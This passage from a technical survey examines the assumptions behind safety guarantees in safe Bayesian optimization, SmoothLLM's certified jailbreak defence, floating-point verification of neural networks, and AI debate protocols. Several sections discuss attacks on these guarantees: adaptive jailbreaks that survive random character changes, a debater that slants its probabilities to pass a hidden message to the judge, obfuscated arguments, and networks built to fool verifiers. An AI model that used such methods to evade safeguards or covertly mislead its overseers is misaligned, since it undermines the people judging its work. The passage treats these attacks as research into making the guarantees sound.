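| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Final performance is 100% if the program ends at the best setting and 0% if it ends at the safety threshold.

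The theorem applies to each function separately, and someone tuning a machine has only one function. With B = 2.5, more than one run in eight tried an unsafe setting for the worst function, even though the average violation rate was below the 1% target. Reporting only the average would make the wrong bound look harmless.

A very cautious bound also has a drawback, because it can prevent exploration. Suppose the starting setting performs 1 above the threshold and its uncertainty is 0.05. If β is 10, the lower limit is 0.5 above the threshold, which leaves room to explore nearby settings. If β is 20, the lower limit equals the threshold and no other setting qualifies. Even the correct bound prevented exploration in 30% of runs, and doubling it raised the share to 68%. An engineer also can't tell how large a bound would be cautious enough, and can't find out by trial and error because the first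 trial already has to be safe.

### Replacing the norm with a slope

The version that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps SafeOpt's Lipschitz bound L and drops the norm. It also requires a number E that the noise never exceeds. After a trial at x returns the reading y, LoSBO adds every x′ that satisfies

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The noise is at most E, so the true performance at x is at least y − E. Moving to x′ can lower it by at most L · d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least h. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which safe setting to try next, but it does not determine which settings count as safe, so an engineer can adjust β freely to improve exploration. The guarantee also holds with certainty instead of high probability.

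In the same experiment, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions themselves and added 10%, so the result doesn't show how LoSBO performs when an engineer guesses L. A guess that is too low makes the method unsafe. Suppose y = 1, E = 0.1 and h = 0. With L = 2, the program accepts settings up to 0.45 away. If the true constant is 3, the performance there could be as low as −0.45.

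The shorter paper suggests deriving *L* from physics or from detailed simulations. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that engineers usually know neither *L* nor the limit on the noise. A Lipschitz bound is easier to interpret than a norm, but it can be very large near the edge of stability. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its state by *a* at each step. It is stable for *a* = 0.9999 and unstable for *a* = 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, a state that began at 1 is about 0.00005 in the first case and 22,000 in the second. If performance depends on the final state, *L* must be at least 100 million, so LoSBO could hardly move from its starting point.

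LoSBO also gives up SafeOpt's guarantee that, under further conditions, it will find the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, though they saw no such failure in their experiments.

### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO still uses the norm but estimates it from the measurements. It generates many random functions from the kernel's family that fit the measurements so far, and its bound is the average of their norms plus a statistical margin. This bound is valid, with a chosen probability, if the random functions' norms are on average at least as large as the real function's norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate this condition, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. They proved a guarantee for the estimate but left the safety of the whole algorithm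 to later work.

The 2025 follow-up gives that proof under a different condition, that the norm of the real function behaves like one more independent draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. If so, a value that few of the random norms exceed is probably above the real norm. The program draws 1,000 functions and picks a value that only about 8% of their norms exceed. The method also needs no separate Lipschitz bound, because a bound on the norm limits how fast f can change.

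A particular machine has one fixed performance function, which did not come from the program's random generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that "we never have access to nature's probability space" and that their method in effect imposes a prior, an assumption about which functions are likely. In their test, the program underestimated the norm of only 2 of 200 functions, well within the guaranteed rate. But they built those functions from random copies of the kernel, much as the program builds its own, so the test provides little evidence about functions from real machines.

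Their experiments on simulated robots are closer to practice. SafeOpt with a small guess for the norm often violated the safety limit, for instance by crashing a lunar lander, while a large guess mostly slowed or stopped exploration. Their method stayed safe in all six simulations and in a 30-trial test on a real pendulum, though one safe run on a pendulum can't show whether the condition was true. At the settings they used, the theorem guarantees a fully safe run with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence.

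### Allowing some violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) gives a guarantee that holds without any condition on the smoothness of f. The user chooses what share of trials may be unsafe, which must be above zero. For example, with 20 trials and a limit of 10%, at most two can be unsafe.

The program keeps a running score that rises after an unsafe trial and falls slowly after a safe one. A higher score makes β larger. If the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the program can try only the settings known from the start to be safe, until the score falls. The limit therefore holds even if the Gaussian process models the machine very badly.

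When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods a badly chosen kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate stayed above 30% for much of a 50-trial run, while their method stayed within its 30% limit. If readings are noisy, their method can misclassify an unsafe trial as safe, so it also needs an upper bound on the probability of large errors. It can estimate this bound from samples of the noise.

The weaker guarantee's acceptability depends on how much harm a violation does. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on movie recommendations, where a violation is a film that the viewer rates below 4 out of 5. They also mention drug trials, where a 10% limit would allow one in ten compounds given to patients to be unsafe. The guarantee limits the number of violations but not their severity, so it would be of little use for a drone that breaks in its first crash.

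### A weaker condition is still a condition

These papers all address the same unrealistic assumption, but some weaken it and others remove it. A new condition is *weaker* than the old one if every system that meets the old one also meets the new one, but not the other way round. A weaker condition is true more often, but someone still has to show that it is true. *Removing* a condition means that the proof works without it, so no one has to check it.

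| Method | Support needed beyond a safe starting point | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Norm bound, Lipschitz bound, limited noise | No unsafe trial, with a chosen probability |
| LoSBO | Lipschitz bound, a strict maximum for the noise | No unsafe trial |
| PACSBO | Random functions have a large enough norm on average | A valid norm bound, with a chosen probability |
| 2025 follow-up | The real norm behaves like a random draw | No unsafe trial, with a chosen probability |
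| Conformal method | A limit on the noise, if readings are noisy | No more than a chosen share of unsafe trials |

LoSBO removes the norm condition, but its condition on noise is stronger than SafeOpt's. SafeOpt allows noise with a bell-curve distribution, which has no maximum, so no value of E is valid for it. The two methods that estimate the norm replace the engineer's guess with an assumption about how typical the machine is, which is neither weaker nor stronger. The conformal method removes the conditions on f but weakens the conclusion.

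All five methods also assume that f stays the same during tuning. If the machine wears out or its load changes, a setting that was safe at the start may no longer be safe, and none of these proofs would apply.

### SmoothLLM's vote

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get an answer anyway. Some attacks add a string of characters, often meaningless to a person, that a computer search has tuned to a particular model. These strings tend to stop working when some of their characters are changed. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore makes N copies of each prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy. The model answers every copy, and an automatic judge classifies each answer as a successful jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns an answer that matches the majority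 verdict.

Let α be the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy. The copies are altered independently, so the probability that the defence succeeds is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. With 5 copies, the defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least 3. An α of 0.9 then gives about 0.99, but 0.6 gives only about 0.68. If α is 0.4, the vote succeeds with probability 0.32, so it does worse than a single copy would. The formula is simple probability, and the difficulty is in justifying a value for α.

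In the original certificate, α comes from a condition called *k-instability*, which requires the attack to fail whenever at least k characters of the added string change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24. On average, 10 of the changes fall in the added string. The chance that at least 6 do is about 97.8%, so if the string is 6-unstable, α is at least about 0.978.

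### Measuring how attacks decay

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each. They started from 500 harmful requests and used two kinds of attack, one that adds a tuned string and one in which a language model keeps rewording the request. As they changed more characters, the attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate levelled off instead of dropping to zero. For the tuned strings on Llama 2, with randomly scattered changes, they fitted the curve

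success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

The curve never falls below 1.3%. When they changed a block of neighbouring characters instead, the fitted floor was 4.3%.

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker condition. An attack is *(k, ε)-unstable* if it succeeds with probability at most ε when at least k of its characters change; k-instability is the case where ε = 0. The new condition multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. In their worked example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve falls below that level at k = 6. For the prompt described above, α is then at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93.

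The old condition assumes that no altered attack works. If some still do, the certificate overstates the model's safety, so the condition is too optimistic, though Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it "overly conservative". The new bound is lower and therefore more realistic.

The paper suggests using 10 copies for a 95% defense success rate. By its formula, 3 copies would already give over 98%, and 10 would give more than 99.99%. The measurements don't support such high figures, because the condition applies to each attack separately, whereas the fitted curve averages over many attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks survived every change and the rest never did. The average attack success rate would be 5%, the same as in the example, but no number of copies would stop more than 95% of the attacks, because every copy of a surviving attack would succeed. To use the vote formula, a developer would have to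 estimate α for each attack and report how it varies, especially for the most resistant ones.

### Attacks that nobody has seen

The numbers k and ε describe an attack that the attacker chooses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra write that their fitted values are specific to one combination of model and attack, and that anyone who deploys the method must fit them again on examples of the relevant threat. The success rate of the reworded requests generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher than that of the tuned strings, because changing a few letters rarely changes what a request means. A value of ε measured on tuned strings would therefore be too low for reworded requests.

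The values can't be estimated for an attack that nobody has seen, because there are no examples to fit. More data on known attacks doesn't solve this. If none of 500 altered prompts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts produced in the same way as those 500. An attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to produce prompts differently, by searching for ones that still work after random changes.

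The certificate excludes part of this danger through the assumption that the attacker can't see the random changes or adjust the prompt in response to them during a single use of the defence. A developer can partly ensure this by keeping the random numbers secret. But an attacker can practise against the same defence on another model, as Robey and colleagues recognized in principle. Kumarappan and Mehrotra treat attacks spread over several turns of a conversation as a separate threat.

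The margin certificate for images has no condition about the attacker, so it also covers small changes that nobody has thought of. An attacker can still exceed the certified radius, but anyone can check this by measuring the change. Inspecting a new prompt, however, does not reveal its ε. If a new attack had an ε of 0.6 at k = 6, the guaranteed α in the example would fall from 0.93 to about 0.39, and the operator would learn this only by testing the attack after it appeared.

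## Checking that the proof covers the program that runs

The proofs in earlier sections treat a network as a function on the real numbers. A computer using floating-point arithmetic keeps only a fixed number of digits of each number and rounds after almost every operation. The running program therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem, so every guarantee also depends on the difference being too small to matter.

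The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

Rounding can also break a property that holds for real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x/(1 + |x|), a function that some networks use and that never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

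A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into parts that they add in parallel. The split depends on the hardware and on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A server can therefore give the same result every time for a given batch but a different result when the same request is batched with others (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications on three Nvidia GPU models, using the standard library in 32-bit precision, and none gave identical results on all three. The differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale, but small differences can change which token a language model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied (*Understanding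 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

### Inputs that defeated verified classifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can defeat a verified classifier. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample in every case. They took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified from each of two data sets and changed their brightness until the guarantee only just held. Using five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions, they then searched within the certified distance of each adjusted image for one that the program that actually runs classified differently.

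They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on handwritten digits and 66 on CIFAR-10. The method of computing convolutions made a large difference. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, but in only 8 that used plain matrix multiplication on a GPU.

These images were unusual because Jia and Rinard had placed them at the very edge of the guarantee. CROWN, a less exact and more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the altered ones, so it gave no false guarantees for them. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network, they defeated CROWN with all five ways of computing convolutions. They also reject the simple remedy of verifying a slightly larger radius than one claims, because nothing limits the rounding error of a network that an adversary supplies, so no fixed allowance is certain to cover it.

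### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier certifies a property only if it holds for the network in exact arithmetic. A *practically sound* verifier certifies a property only if it holds for every output the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic achieves only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network also runs in exact arithmetic.

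To show how far apart the two can be, they prepared networks whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One of them classified handwritten digits with these accuracies:

| Images per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The weights and test images were the same throughout. This network would look like an excellent classifier when tested on a PyTorch GPU with ten images at a time, but would misclassify almost every image when run on one at a time.

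Szász and colleagues gave four such networks to eight well-known verifiers. All eight caught the problem in the network above, but each failed on at least two of the other three. One of the two networks that all eight missed depended on whether the program used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The other depended on the order of addition, but its bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard.

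The verifiers had no description of the deployment environment, so these failures refute any claim that a certificate holds wherever the network runs. A claim about one known environment is easier to support. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds them outwards, bounds the deployed output if it uses the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rule. It may not do so if the order is unknown or varies, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

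### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

Murray found a check for Lipschitz certificates that accounts for rounding without knowing the order of addition. It keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds a separate limit on how far the program's output can differ from that network's. Raising the Lipschitz bound instead would not work, because rounding makes the output jump, like the staircase in Goodfellow's example.

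Let K be a Lipschitz bound on the gap between the winning score and a rival, which is at most √2 times the bound L in the margin certificate. Let m be the margin that the program computes for the input x. The exact margin at x is at least m − E₁, where E₁ limits the effect of rounding there. Moving the input by up to ε lowers the exact margin by at most Kε. At the new input, rounding can lower the computed margin again, by at most E₂. The prediction is therefore safe if

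m − Kε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every rival. Treating the two error terms as fixed, the certified radius falls from m/K to (m − E₁ − E₂)/K. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.5 and K = 1.414, errors that add up to 0.1 reduce the radius from 1.06 to 0.99. If they add up to 1.5 or more, there is no certificate.

Murray computes the error terms layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its input. The check also has to prove that no number grows too large for the format. If the rounding errors are small and the layers have no bias terms, adding up the contributions gives a lost radius of about

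2‖x‖ · Σ (n + 1) · u · ρ,

where the sum runs over the layers, n is the number of inputs to a layer, and u is the largest relative error from rounding one operation. The ratio ρ compares the spectral norm of the weight matrix after removing all minus signs with its ordinary spectral norm. Doubling the number of similar layers therefore doubles the lost radius. The table uses an input of length 10 and layers with n = 256 and ρ = 5.

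| Number format | Radius lost with 10 layers | With 20 layers | Certified accuracy lost in Murray's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | None |
| 32-bit | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.2 to 3.6 points on five networks, 19 on a sixth |
| 16-bit | Over 100 | Over 200 | All of it |

Murray's tests varied width rather than depth. On a physics data set, widening each of a network's five hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.4% to 5.9% of test inputs. The 16-bit result assumes that the program also keeps its running sums in 16 bits. Many accelerators keep them in 32 bits, which should reduce the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

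The network that lost 19 points was a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose certified accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.0%. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 0.8 points, so size was not the cause. The formula explains the difference. CIFAR-10 inputs are nearly three times as long as the characters, so rounding reduces the radius more. The required radius was also smaller, 0.141 instead of 0.3, so there was less of it to lose.

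Much of this loss comes from worst-case assumptions. Before deployment, an engineer can run the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, measure how far the 32-bit results differ, and use that difference to tighten the error terms while keeping the proof valid. This raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%, and certifying an image still took only about 14 milliseconds.

The error limit holds for any order of adding the products, so changing the batch size doesn't invalidate the certificate as long as every operation still rounds in the standard way. The machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order. Neither version covers GPUs' special matrix circuits or software that merges several operations into one.

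### Errors in the certifier

A certifier is also a program, so it can have rounding errors and bugs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found successful attacks inside radii that had been wrongly certified because of rounding errors, and recommends interval arithmetic as a defence. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) found programming errors in the certifier that Leino and colleagues published with GloRo. On one network, that certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

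They then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions. On the three networks they tested, its certified accuracy was within about 0.2 points of the unverified program's. But computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the certifier accepts only simple ReLU networks without bias terms.

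Its proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, so Murray's counterexamples apply to it. Murray's newer certifier covers the network's rounding and computes the CIFAR-10 norms in 20 seconds. Its mathematics is machine-checked, but the 2,000 lines of Python that carry it out are not. Users must therefore currently choose between a certifier with verified code and one with a proof that covers rounding.

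### Verifying the code or changing the arithmetic

A more direct approach is to verify the network's source code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

Another option is to run the network on integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so the verifier and the program can agree exactly. Jia and Rinard recommend this kind of *quantized* network but note that researchers know less about training robust ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification is still NP-complete at a fixed precision, as it is for exact arithmetic. Quantizing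 a network changes the function it computes, so the certificate has to come from the quantized version.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes hardware that computes with real numbers to whatever precision the proof requires, but this work is at an early stage.

Engineers can also fix the order of operations. Cooper and colleagues did this for a language model's linear layers, and their results matched bit for bit on all three GPU models. Their code ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for getting identical results on different GPUs. Attention and normalization still use the ordinary code. Fixing the order doesn't remove the rounding error, but it gives a verifier a single program to analyse.

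### When rounding matters

Rounding hardly matters for an ordinary network and an ordinary input. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that refute the Dafny program's certificates for its three original 32-bit networks, and found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, and a search at those radii around every certified test image found no such pairs. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, the refuting pairs were up to 0.009 apart, which is not negligible compared with a radius of 0.141.

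The results change if an adversary supplies the network. Murray altered the three networks, lowering their accuracy by less than two points and leaving their Lipschitz bounds unchanged. The Dafny program still certified most of the digit images. At the standard radii, however, Murray found false certificates for 24 ordinary test images on the first network, 204 on the second and 370 on the third. These are minimum counts, since the search could miss some. The new certifier rejected these images and every other image on the altered networks.

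A company that trains its own classifier and certifies natural images in 32-bit arithmetic can therefore treat rounding as a small correction. But it needs a proof that covers rounding if it downloads weights from a stranger, or if attackers can design their own inputs, as Jia and Rinard did.

### Tying a certificate to a build

Rounding is only one way the program can differ from the network in the proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists more ordinary ones, such as a different rule for padding the edges of an image, or an export tool that records only the operations from one run. A certificate for the wrong padding rule is valid, but for a different network from the one that runs. Manino and colleagues add that ONNX, the common file format for exchanging networks, leaves out details that a verifier would need. A certificate should therefore come with a record of the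 build it applies to.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes of the weights and the exported network | Fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing creates a new network that needs a new certificate |
| Preprocessing, padding and the scale of the inputs | A radius of 0.1 means something different if pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 |
| Number format of every operation, including running sums and the treatment of extremely small numbers | GPUs often run "32-bit" multiplications in a format that keeps far fewer digits, and PyTorch's switch for this doesn't affect every library |
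| Processor model, software versions and kernel settings | Automatic tuning chose the same settings on all three of Cooper and colleagues' GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes |
| Number of processors and permitted batch sizes | Both can change the order of addition |
| The complete input, including text that software adds | One language model's template inserted the date, which looked like a hardware difference when tests ran past midnight |
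| Certifier version, norm bounds, error terms and assumptions about rounding | Someone else can then repeat the calculation and see which builds it covers |

The operator can also store a few hundred inputs with their exact outputs and rerun them whenever the system starts. If the build is meant to be deterministic, a single differing bit shows that something changed, and the system should stop issuing certificates until an engineer finds the cause. If every bit matches, the test has still covered only the stored inputs. Szász and colleagues' networks could pass such a test at one batch size and fail at another, so the stored inputs should run at every batch size the server allows.

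## Debate theorems and the stability they require

Some AI outputs are too long for people to check in full. If a language model drafts a long contract, a lawyer can judge any one clause but can't read the whole document every time the developer needs feedback for training. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* to address this problem. One AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, until they narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a person to judge.

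Several theorems prove that honest debaters win under certain conditions. The main condition is that small errors in individual judgements cause only a small change in the final answer, which resembles a Lipschitz bound.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models a task as a computation M with T steps, in some of which a person answers a yes-or-no question. An *oracle* O represents human judgement. Because people disagree, it answers yes to each question with some probability, such as the share of raters who would say yes. "Doubly efficient" means that honest debaters need only a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

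Debater A claims that M answers yes with probability at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this. Each step of M then has three parts.

1. A states the probability that this step gives a 1 rather than a 0.
2. Both debaters supply a random number, and the sum decides the outcome with the stated probability, so neither can choose it.
3. B may challenge the stated probability, which ends the debate.

If B challenges a probability that A has stated, the judge puts that one question to human raters many times, and A loses if their answers differ too much from the stated probability. If B never challenges, the judge accepts the outcome of the last step. In the paper's example, the debaters review studies of caffeine and learning. If A states that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in some study and B challenges this, the raters need to look only at that study.

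### Small errors that add up

The judge can catch a large error at one step, but A could instead slightly misstate the probability at every step. Suppose M answers yes only if 1,000 checks all succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.9995. M then answers yes with probability 0.61. If A states 0.999 for every check, the implied probability of a yes falls to 0.37. Detecting the change in any single check would take thousands of ratings.

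The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*. Let O′ be any other oracle, and let ε be the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering yes to any question. For every input, M must satisfy

|P(M says yes using O) − P(M says yes using O′)| < K · ε.

In the example, an error of 0.0005 changes the result by 0.24, so K is at least 478.

Every T-step computation meets the condition with K of order T. If we run M once with each oracle, using the same random numbers, the oracles' answers differ at any given step with probability at most ε. The two runs therefore diverge with probability at most Tε.

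K can be much smaller. If M picks one of its questions at random and returns the answer, K is about 1 no matter how many questions it asks. If M takes a majority vote, K depends on how close the vote is. When two thirds of the answers are certain to be yes and the rest are certain to be no, an error must reach about 1/4 to overturn the result, so K is about 4. When every answer is close to a coin toss, K is about 0.8√T.

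### What K costs

The proof sets d = 150K, so errors below 1/d at every step change the final probability by less than K/d = 1/150. To keep errors this small, the judge rejects a challenged probability if it is off by 1/(4d) or more. Measuring a proportion ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many samples, so the number of human judgements grows with K². Carrying out the computation directly takes up to T judgements, so debate saves effort only when K grows more slowly than √T.

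For a computation with T = 1,000,000 steps, the figures are as follows.

| | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements without debate | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Query bound K², without its constant factor | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest error the judge tolerates | 1/6,000 | 1/600,000 |
| Judgements with the printed constants | 2 billion | 20 trillion |

Counting only the K² factor, debate needs a ten-thousandth as many judgements when K is 10, and saves nothing when K is 1,000. But with the constant factor included, the printed protocol requires 192d² · ln 100 samples, about 2 billion for K = 10, so debate would save effort only on computations longer than that. Using a sharper standard inequality would cut this number sixfold. The paper's Lean version of the theorem uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean ones.

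The debaters need similar precision. With K = 10, an honest debater must predict at every step, to within about 1/12,000, what share of raters would say yes. The paper acknowledges that this may overestimate the power of AI systems.

K is "only assumed", the weakest of the four statuses a condition can have. Underestimating K leads the judge to tolerate errors large enough for a dishonest debater to win.

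### A Lipschitz network does not make K small

K depends on the plan of reasoning, not on the network that carries it out. Even if a 1-Lipschitz network answered each of the 1,000 checks above, a plan that needs all of them to succeed would have a K of at least 478. If the transformer with a proven bound of 10²⁶⁴ carried out a plan that returns one randomly chosen judgement, K would still be about 1.

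A network's Lipschitz constant also differs from K in that it relates changes in vectors, while K relates changes in probabilities. If a model replaces the human raters, a Lipschitz bound can limit how much its judgements change when its input changes slightly. The plan may then multiply the change in judgements by up to K.

### Errors that the judge shares or tolerates

The theorem treats human judgement as the standard of truth. Irving asks separately whether every slightly altered version of the original computation is safe and whether training for debate produces one of those versions. Systematic human bias can make some of the altered versions unsafe. If K is 10 and raters are biased by 3 percentage points, the final probability could be off by up to 30 points, and B could not win a challenge because the raters would agree with A.

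The tolerance also gives an honest-looking debater some freedom in the probabilities it states. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a debater that shifts every stated probability by less than 1/(16d). This barely changes its chance of winning, but the direction of the shifts can convey a message. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater could use them to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame.

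The information conveyed can provably grow at least in proportion to T times the square of the shift, until the message is complete. With K = 10 and a million steps, that product is at most about 0.002, so a debater would probably need a much longer debate. With K = 1, the product is a hundred times as large, because a smaller K lets the judge tolerate larger errors. More stable reasoning therefore gives a debater more room to slant its reports.

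As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let B challenge the average error over the last W steps, which exposes steady shifts of 1/(d√W) or more. By their formulas, this detects shifts in the range they analyse only if W exceeds 256. They assume the K-Lipschitz condition and don't measure K.

### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. In recursive debate, A instead splits a claim into subclaims, B picks one to dispute, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what remains. But Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can win by hiding an error where neither side can find it, which is known as the **obfuscated arguments problem**.

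Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A splits the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. So B knows that A's argument contains an error, but will almost certainly choose a range about which A told the truth.

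In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026, first posted in 2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues change B's task from finding the error to just estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. The two sides are now called the *prover* and the *estimator*.

1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator gives a probability for that answer.
2. The prover bets that the latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
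3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims. An agreed rule turns these into a new estimate for the claim, and the prover gains if the estimate moved in the direction of the bet.
4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the new estimate.

In the factoring example, the estimator can state that one of the ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. It then assigns probability 0 to the claim that the number is prime and 0.999 to each subclaim. The prover can't find a subclaim whose estimate is badly wrong, so it gains almost nothing from the false argument.

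### Stability stated exactly

The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. If the number is prime, each probability of 0.999 is wrong by only 0.001, but the estimator can still combine them to deny a true conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so the honest prover needs an argument in which small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion.

Let z be the true answers to the q subclaims and f the rule that combines them. Let z′ be any random set of answers in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is **ρ-stable** if, for every ε above zero and every such z′,

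P(f(z′) ≠ f(z)) ≤ ρ · ε.

This condition must hold for every claim the debate might reach. Every split is q-stable, because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one answer is wrong. Stability therefore saves work only if ρ is well below q, just as the earlier theorem requires K to be well below T.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who wrote the 2026 version with others, found the mistake and corrected it by using the overall probability that each answer is wrong instead.

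The corrected definition also allows errors to share a cause. The first version built stable arguments from majority votes over independent pieces of evidence. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, considers the case where all the evidence relies on one source that is wrong with probability ε. Each piece, and therefore the vote, is then wrong with probability ε, however many pieces there are. If errors have a correlation of even 0.01, any amount of evidence is equivalent to at most 100 independent pieces. The corrected definition does not assume independence, but it guarantees only that the error is at most ρε, not that it shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates.

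### Which questions are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that many useful questions meet the condition, particularly those that people settle by pooling uncertain evidence. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and we accept the majority finding. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 4.

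For any majority vote, ρ is the number of votes for the winning side divided by the number that would have to change to reverse the result. The last column of the table gives ρ⁵ because the work required by a debate with five rounds of splitting grows as ρ⁵.

| Rule and evidence | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, all in favour | 1.98 | 30 |
| Majority of 99, 66 in favour | 3.9 | 880 |
| Majority of 99, 55 in favour | 9.2 | 65,000 |
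| Majority of 99, 50 in favour | 50 | 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9.5 billion |

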